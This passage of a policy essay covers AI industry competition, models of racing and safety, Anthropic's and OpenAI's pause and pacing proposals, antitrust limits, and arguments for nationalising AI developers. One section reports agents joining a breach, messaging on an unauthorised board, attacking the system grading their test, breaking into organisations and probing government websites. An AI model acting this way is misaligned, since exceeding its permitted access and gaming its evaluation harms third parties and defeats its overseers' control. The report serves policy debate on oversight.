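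Competition among suppliers is already limited, because a handful of companies own most of the compute. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic may still be paying the same cloud company indirectly. Google supplies Anthropic and also competes with it, and a supplier in that position could give its own models priority when chips are short. Competition authorities could require equal access to compute, which would address the problem more directly than taking over the developers.

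Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* replies that dominance often fades by itself. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, and Reason argues that regulating Facebook as a utility might have made its position permanent. But Facebook's owner had bought Instagram, so some of those teenagers may have moved to another of its products. Dominance in AI may also fade more slowly than in social media, because a rival to Google's data centres would take years to build, while teenagers can switch apps in a minute.

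### Duplicated work and public research

Rival companies also spend money on training similar models. Whether this is wasteful depends on how different their methods are. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 30% chance of working. If four teams try unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If all four try the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is still 30%, the same as with one team.

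AI companies try different approaches, but they soon converge. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek and Google had their own. This copying duplicates a lot of work, but it also stops one company from keeping a discovery to itself.

Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of approaches and dropping the less promising ones as results came in. But he added that each team would need to see the others' results, which competing companies have reason to hide. In principle, a government could fund several teams and make them share their results. Arrow also reported Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky research and to centralise too much, although better policies could correct the second tendency.

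Companies also build on research they didn't pay for. Arrow expected this, because a firm can rarely charge everyone who benefits from a basic discovery, and a discovery does the most good when anyone can use it for free. He concluded that private companies would spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that governments or other non-profit bodies would have to finance it.

Senator Bernie Sanders goes further, arguing that AI was "built on our collective intelligence" and that the public should therefore own a large part of the biggest companies. Reason magazine replies that people who use an idea don't owe something to everyone who contributed to it. Whoever is right about fairness, Arrow's argument supports public funding of research and doesn't require public ownership of the companies that use it. Arrow suggested that governments give research contracts to individuals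 and let them rent the equipment, which today could mean paying independent researchers who rent compute.

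## Does competition make AI companies cut corners on safety?

The close rivalry that encourages AI companies to innovate could also lead to racing, in which they skip or rush safety work for fear that a rival will overtake them. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies can feel this pressure without giving in to it.

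### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each company has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

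The companies may also dislike losing to each other. In the model, enmity (e) measures this dislike, and a company gets a payoff of 1 − e if a rival succeeds. A company doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two companies have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, both know this, and e = 1. The weaker company gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would drop nearly all its precautions if that let it win. Its score would then be almost 0.9. To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. At that level, the leader wins but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

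Now let e = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.6, and the weaker company would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win. Winning that way would be worth less than 0.3 to the weaker company, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So it doesn't try, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Companies usually don't know in advance how capable they will be, so the model also averages over many possible races. The table applies the model's formulas to capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

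| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any company's capability | Each company knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two companies, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five companies, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five companies, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding companies makes cutting corners more attractive here because each company has less to lose. When no company has any information and e = 1, a fully careful company that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, however many rivals it has. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. With two companies, it would have won half the races, so the added risk cancels the gain, but with five it would have won only a fifth, so the company benefits from the cut.

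Knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to skip precautions. But neither pattern always holds. When companies know only their own capability, mainly the weak ones take risks, and adding companies makes a weak one less likely to win. If capabilities range up to 4 and e = 0.5, going from two companies to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

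Racing leaves the companies themselves worse off than if they had all been careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper on getting developers to share very large profits, restates the model and gives a formula for each company's expected payoff. For two fully hostile companies that know each other's capabilities, the payoff is 0.29 each, calculated before they learn which is stronger. It would be 0.5 each if both took every precaution, but neither can safely do so alone.

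The real race has no single finish line. Developers release a new model every few months and can recover from losing the lead, which should make them less desperate than the companies in the model. But races in the model are most dangerous when the leaders are close, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The model's percentages depend on invented numbers, but it does explain why a company that would prefer to be careful might not be.

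### When would rivals slow down on their own?

*Racing to the precipice* has each company choose its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies can go. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means waiting for safety research to catch up.

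Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever the companies are ahead of safety research. Let k be the rate at which profits grow when both go at full speed, g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and r the rate at which companies discount future profits. Starting level with each other and with safety research, each company's future is worth the following multiple of its current yearly profit:

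Both race: 1 / (r − k + λ)

Both pace: 1 / (r − gk)

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ, the yearly risk of disaster from racing, is greater than (1 − g)k. If profits grow by 20% a year at full speed (k = 0.2) and safety research moves half as fast (g = 0.5), the threshold is a 10% risk each year. With a discount rate r of 30%, racing is worth 6.7 years of current profit at a 5% risk and 4 years at a 15% risk. Pacing is worth 5 years of current profit in both cases.

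This qualifies the earlier model, because self-interested rivals can hold back without government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can last, depending largely on what each company expects of the other. But the companies in this model count only their own lost profits, and in the example they would do better by racing at a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe, a risk hardly anyone else would accept.

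The two models also have different implications for secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. When companies can respond to each other, as they can in reality, openness lets them check that a rival has slowed down. This is a good reason to let outsiders inspect unreleased models.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle zone, where careful and reckless play are both stable. In a simplified version of its game, two careful players earn 59 each. If one turns reckless, that player earns 121.6 unless an accident wipes out the gain. Careful play is therefore stable only if the chance of an accident is at least 51.5%. Two reckless players earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong, while one who became careful alone would earn 5.4,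 so neither has a reason to change until the risk passes 92%. As the title indicates, players who fell behind drove the unsafe play. That supports law professor Stavros Gadinis's doubt about judging Anthropic by its caution while it felt ahead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. So rivalry can reduce care in several models, although the conditions under which it does so differ.

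### Can safety be good for business?

Amodei answers these models with what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Published safety methods can also spread because rivals are free to copy them.

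Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The blogger thezvi suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. A company also has more influence over its rivals if it is ahead, and he accepts that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

Customers can punish carelessness only if they find out about it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a chance that a reckless developer is exposed and loses all its customers. If a careful company would earn 40 and an unexposed reckless one 70, the reckless company earns less on average once the chance of exposure passes 43%. According to Loupia's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that customers reward safety.

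The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach suggests that the penalty for an accident is much smaller than losing every customer. The breach was widely known, and four months later investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, although the valuation might have been higher without it. Liability could add to the penalty, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Amodei wants safety laws as well as lawsuits, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

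### Anthropic's pause pledge

The clearest case of competition changing a safety policy came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards the company should have before it builds or releases more capable models, and Anthropic had promised to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

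That is close to the logic of *Racing to the precipice*, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. It may describe the race correctly, but it means the promise no longer applies when rivals are close, which is when danger is greatest in the paper's model. Dropping a promise to pause doesn't show that Anthropic tested any particular model less carefully.

### Break-ins and pauses

The July breach at Hugging Face involved about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Hundreds of them joined the attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system grading their cybersecurity test.

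Anthropic had this problem too. The same month, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

These were failures of basic precautions, but the public accounts don't establish that fear of a rival caused them. A hurried company might skip the work of isolating a test, but so might a poorly managed company with no rivals.

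OpenAI also slowed down after its July incident. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and interrupted work on its next model, Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. So OpenAI doesn't always put speed first, though most of these decisions came after something had gone wrong.

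Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects have continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

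Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and some evidence supports that. When Anthropic took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June, it was ahead by about three weeks of progress. A six-week delay that carried through to release would have erased that lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to its business. It also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes the delay happened, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

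Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay was announced. Index funds were due to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster. This is a mildly encouraging sign that investors don't always punish caution.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September Amodei had decided that careful work inside each company wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of badly behaved agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

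He thought pausing would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models show deception and other faults that researchers can study. He wrote that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two for this work before AI became critically capable, it could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

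Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. This is the best recent example of the imitation between competitors that Amodei describes. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both want to protect trade secrets from rivals.

Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the general direction. Google has meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With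 A Press Office* (2026), a polemical article against Amodei's proposals.

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution he thinks is possible when rivals must follow the same rule. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

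None of this had become law by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that only large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the proposed rules. He calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. His concern is fair for audits and paperwork, but a waiting period for the most capable models would mainly burden the companies asking for it.

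Several states have gone further than Congress. Tam notes in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

### Does competition law prevent an agreement to slow down?

A company can slow down on its own, but agreeing with rivals to do so is legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a deal on the pace of AI as a deal to restrict output. A law meant to encourage joint research offers only partial protection.

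Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI business. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money. According to Huamani, they don't object to each company slowing down on its own. The claim has not been tested in court, and public statements of support are not the same as a binding agreement.

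Amodei asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits. Altman said they didn't need to wait for one before starting on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors.

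Most of the specialists who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Many would welcome official guidance, such as a Justice Department letter on whether it would challenge a particular plan. Companies have had little guidance since December 2024, when the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It still hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

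One respondent pointed out that good intentions may not be a defence. An engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

This strictness exists because rivals can also agree to be less careful. Loupia cites the European carmakers that colluded over emissions technology by agreeing not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An exemption for AI companies could protect the same kind of agreement unless someone independent checked its terms.

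Competition law therefore hinders the direct agreement on pace that Amodei wants, but it doesn't rule out other approaches. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Congress could also impose the same waiting period on all companies, so they wouldn't need to agree on one themselves.

### Would a state-owned developer have been more careful?

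Nobody can tell from these events whether competition makes AI companies cut corners on safety. As with speed, no state laboratory works at the same frontier to compare the companies with. The break-ins happened under private competition because all the comparable work happens there.

Counting incidents at a future state laboratory wouldn't settle the question either, because the laboratory might run fewer tests or keep its failures secret on grounds of national security. Its caution would also depend on the government in charge. An American state laboratory would currently answer to President Trump, who responded to the call for a slowdown by describing the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX".

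Differences between private companies offer some indirect evidence. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the other five companies did better than a D. The grades came before the incidents of 2026, and they partly depend on whether companies publish their policies. But all eight companies were competing, and some were much more careful than others on the institute's measures, so competition can't fully explain how careful a company is. If a state laboratory submitted to the same grading, it would at least allow a first comparison with private companies.

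## What would nationalising an AI company involve?

The quickest way for a government to get a frontier laboratory would be to take over a company that already runs one. Schneier and Sanders propose this for OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. Under their proposal, each company's researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and its computing side would become a utility with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices.

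The economic argument for nationalisation is that new models lose their value so quickly that the companies may never make a lasting profit, even though people find the products useful. A public owner could keep the service running anyway. It could also refuse advertising, train only on licensed material and spend no more on training than the public benefit justified.

The utility half of the plan is incomplete because the two companies rent almost all their compute. The government would have to keep paying Microsoft, Amazon and Google for it, or also take over part of those companies, which aren't failing.

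Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also links a takeover to a crash, arguing that taxpayers should own the industry if they bail it out.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalising them without waiting for a crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and cites an Anthropic researcher who sees a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. He also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would have regulators block a model's release if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman unfairly reads this as permission to harm up to 50, but a limit on when regulators may block a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. He argues more convincingly that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they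 can't tell whether warnings like the researcher's are sincere or meant to impress investors.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that competition and the profit motive pull developers away from safety. They write from post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth as a goal. They suggest turning the main laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership. Because AI affects everyone and not only a company's staff, they also see a strong argument for nationalising its development, or moving it to an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

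A nationalised laboratory would no longer have to please shareholders, but it would face the same pressure from the state if the government wanted it to raise economic growth or stay ahead of China.

### How could the US government take over a company?

The US government could buy the company's shares, but Congress would have to provide the money and the existing owners would have to agree to sell. At Anthropic, the seven founders hold just over half the votes, so the government couldn't gain control by buying everyone else's stock.

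If the owners refused to sell, Congress could authorise the use of eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use. Governments mostly use it for land, but they can also use it to take a business. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires "just compensation", which normally means the market price. The owners couldn't keep the company, but they could go to court over how much it was worth.

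Ackerman would pay no compensation, as he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) after readers mistook his column for a bailout plan. One reader had pointed him to the huge sums France paid for its nationalisations in the 1980s. The Takings Clause is a serious obstacle to his plan. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that even Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the big AI companies' stock would violate it. Sanders presents his plan as a tax payable in shares, which gives him a legal argument that an outright seizure would lack.

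Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that he had already recommended in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct scarce materials and finance new production. It originally also let the president requisition some property, with compensation, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, so Ackerman would need a new law.

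The act's remaining powers also have limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the act against Anthropic during their dispute. But the act's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, so a court might have had to decide whether Claude without its restrictions was a new product or something Anthropic already supplied.

The steel seizure case also limits what a president could do alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners kept their property, but their managers had to run the mills for the government. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman this power. Congress had considered a similar power in 1947 and rejected it.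 The ruling still allows nationalisation, but Congress would normally have to authorise it.

### What would it cost?

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion, so buying both companies at these valuations would cost about $2.75 trillion. That is nearly 14 times the annual federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

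The price of a takeover would depend heavily on its date. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day and fell to about $83.46 before trading opened the next morning. Across the whole company, that is a difference of about $570 billion, or almost three years of federal research spending.

The comparison with a yearly budget exaggerates the cost in one respect, because the government would own two valuable companies in return. Its real loss would be any fall in their value after the takeover. If they lost half their value because researchers left and customers moved elsewhere, the public would lose almost $1.4 trillion.

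Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, the government would wait to buy the companies until their market value had fallen. If it fell by 95%, the government could buy both for less than $140 billion, but it would then have to fund them. At the rate of its latest quarter, OpenAI's operating loss would be about $44 billion a year, more than a fifth of the research budget.

Waiting for the price to fall makes less sense for someone who shares Ackerman's fears. A company whose models seem about to transform the economy will probably be expensive, and those are the models he most wants under public control. By the time it became cheap, either investors would have lost faith in the technology or a rival would have built something better.

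### Soft nationalisation

A government can gain much of the control it wants without buying anything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will add powers over AI labs in stages and consider a full takeover only if those powers fail or a crisis occurs.

The process starts with reporting. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results and details of their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, but his own order of June 2026 set up a scheme for pre-release access, in which developers can give the government 30 days to test a new model under confidentiality rules before the public can use it. The order rejects licensing and the scheme is voluntary, although several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects them to take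 part.

The next step is to set conditions on release, such as limits on who may use a model or a ban on publishing it for anyone to download. A further step is directed capacity, where the government decides how a company uses some of its compute, gives the company priority for chips and power, and moves part of its work into secure facilities. A developer at that stage would resemble a defence contractor, privately owned but dependent on the state.

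The Cairo Review lists events that could speed this up:

- a model with dangerous new abilities, especially if its own developer thinks it unsafe to release
- a large training run that officials learn about too late
- armed forces that come to depend on AI
- a Chinese breakthrough

Mythos was an early case of a model with a dangerous new ability. When Anthropic restricted it, the company accepted that some models are too risky to release like ordinary products, which is also the main argument for letting a government decide whether to release them.

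### The Fable 5 restriction

The export order of June 2026 shows how conditions on release can work. It led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone, including Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, but had given no evidence or details. The company thought the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.

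Amazon's cloud business, which supplies much of Anthropic's compute, had reportedly helped to trigger the order by alerting officials to the problem. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators of AI. They are well placed to notice misuse, but some sell rival models, which gives them a reason to report a competitor's problems more readily than their own.

The restriction was temporary. Officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised the decision together, and it remained unclear who had the authority to decide when a model was safe enough. Whether or not the government was right about the jailbreak, it took two leading products off the market without owning any shares. The Cairo Review warns that customers who fear another sudden cut-off may turn to open models, particularly Chinese ones, which the US government can't switch off.

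### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government had much less success getting a company to do something. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't give up its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

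On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation under one of the laws unlawful, because that law covered only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

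In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law defines the risk more broadly, to include anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful limits that officials disliked. National Law Review says that even the ability to send customers a software update might count as a risk.

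In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before doing the required review, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for it. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

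Despite this pressure, Anthropic kept its restrictions. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it couldn't make the company produce a version without the restrictions. Anthropic says the ban lost it billions of dollars in business, yet it still carried out one of the largest share sales in history. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it harder to refuse.

Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed. A government that depends on a product it can't fully control has a reason to want to own the company that makes it.

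### Would the staff stay?

A government that bought an AI company would be paying largely for its researchers, who could then leave. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would. They would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees go, and they hope others would stay for the original mission of developing AI safely in the public interest.

That might work if the whole industry had collapsed. But if Google, Meta and xAI were still hiring, the government could end up with the existing models while the people who knew how to build the next ones left for competitors. That could be worse for safety than no takeover, especially if they joined less careful companies.

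The government wouldn't have to limit researchers to civil-service salaries. Private contractors or universities run nearly all of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, and their scientists aren't civil servants. Congress could use the same arrangement for AI and pay more than the civil service does, though probably not the tens of millions that top researchers now earn.

China's behaviour suggests that the staffing problem is real. Its government could take over a private laboratory far more easily than Washington could, but it mostly steers its AI companies from outside. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms. The article attributes this approach to the risk that a seized laboratory would lose its best people and fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute.

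A related worry is that nationalisation could slow decisions, since a state laboratory might need approval from several offices before it trained or released anything. The delay could leave more time for safety work, but a government that nationalised a company to win a military race would have a strong incentive to skip the extra approvals.

### Who would control what the model does?

Opponents also fear what a government would do with a model it owned. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned against nationalisation, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy says that even half-ownership would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry.

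Millions of people ask AI models about politics, history and the law. Officials who owned a model could have it retrained to favour their own account of these subjects, and users might not notice. A private owner could do the same, but its customers can switch to a rival, and it doesn't control the police or the tax office.

Schneier and Sanders reply that democratic oversight would make a public model more open and responsive to the public than a private one. This is plausible for an agency that publishes its training methods and lets outsiders test its models, but much less so for a laboratory that does classified work, where even many members of Congress might not know what the model was for.

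The Pentagon dispute illustrates the surveillance objection. If the government had owned Anthropic, officials could have lifted the company's ban on mass surveillance and replaced any manager who resisted, though surveillance law would still have applied.

That refusal was never complete protection, because the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Ackerman would add that nobody elected Anthropic's founders to decide what the military may do. Even so, when there are several private companies, each can refuse a government's request, and the government would remove some of those checks by buying the companies.

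### What does ownership add to regulation?

A government could achieve many of the aims of nationalisation through regulation instead. Congress could require outside testing, incident reports, secure storage and a waiting period before release from every AI developer at once, whereas buying only Anthropic would give the government no more control over Google.

| What a government might want | What regulation can do | What ownership would add |
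|---|---|---|
| To know how risky a model is | Require tests, reports and access for inspectors | Access to all the company's records and staff |
| To delay or stop a release | Set conditions in advance, or issue an order as it did in June 2026 | The power to stop a model for reasons that no rule foresaw |
| More safety research | Require a minimum amount of money or compute | A choice of projects, people and priorities |
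| Less pressure to make a profit | Weaken it through liability or taxes | An owner that can do without profit, if it chooses to |
| A model for uses the company rejects | Offer contracts, or try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act | The power to order the change, within the law |
| The same limits for all developers | Apply one rule to the whole industry | Nothing, unless the state buys every developer |

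Ownership mainly adds the residual right of control described in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, which is the power to decide whatever the rules leave open. For safety, this power is most valuable when researchers discover an unexpected danger and the company would lose money by stopping. An owner could stop the work the same day, while a regulator might need months to write a rule. A law that let regulators order a short emergency pause would provide much of this benefit without the state having to buy the company.

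The same power would let an owner remove a safeguard the same day. If Congress nationalised a developer, it could guard against this in the founding law by banning mass surveillance and giving the laboratory's directors fixed terms, so that a president couldn't easily replace them. Someone would still have to enforce those limits against the government's own laboratory. But to lift the surveillance ban openly, a president would have to ask Congress to change the law, whereas Anthropic can change its terms of service whenever it likes.

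## Would one government-led project be safer than several private ones?

A single project would leave no rivals in the country or alliance, whereas a government that bought one AI company would leave the others free to carry on as before. A government could create a single project by merging the existing developers or by shutting down all except the leader.

Much of the current debate began in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published the book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. This was mainly a forecast, but he also called the project the only sane option.

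He thought the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, so the project needn't involve formal nationalisation.

Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could protect its models from Chinese spies. He also objected to chief executives commanding what might become the world's most powerful weapon, since democracies put elected governments in charge of their armies. He expected competing companies to rush through the most dangerous period, when someone might have to decide within days whether confusing test results justified a delay. He wasn't confident that a government project would handle that period well either.

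Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The US government has since taken more control through its June 2026 export order and its scheme for testing models before release. But the companies hadn't merged by late 2026, and Aschenbrenner's forecast date hasn't passed.

### Would there be less racing at home?

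Six months after that prediction, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Hadshar and Davidson published the comparison as a rough research note and asked for criticism.

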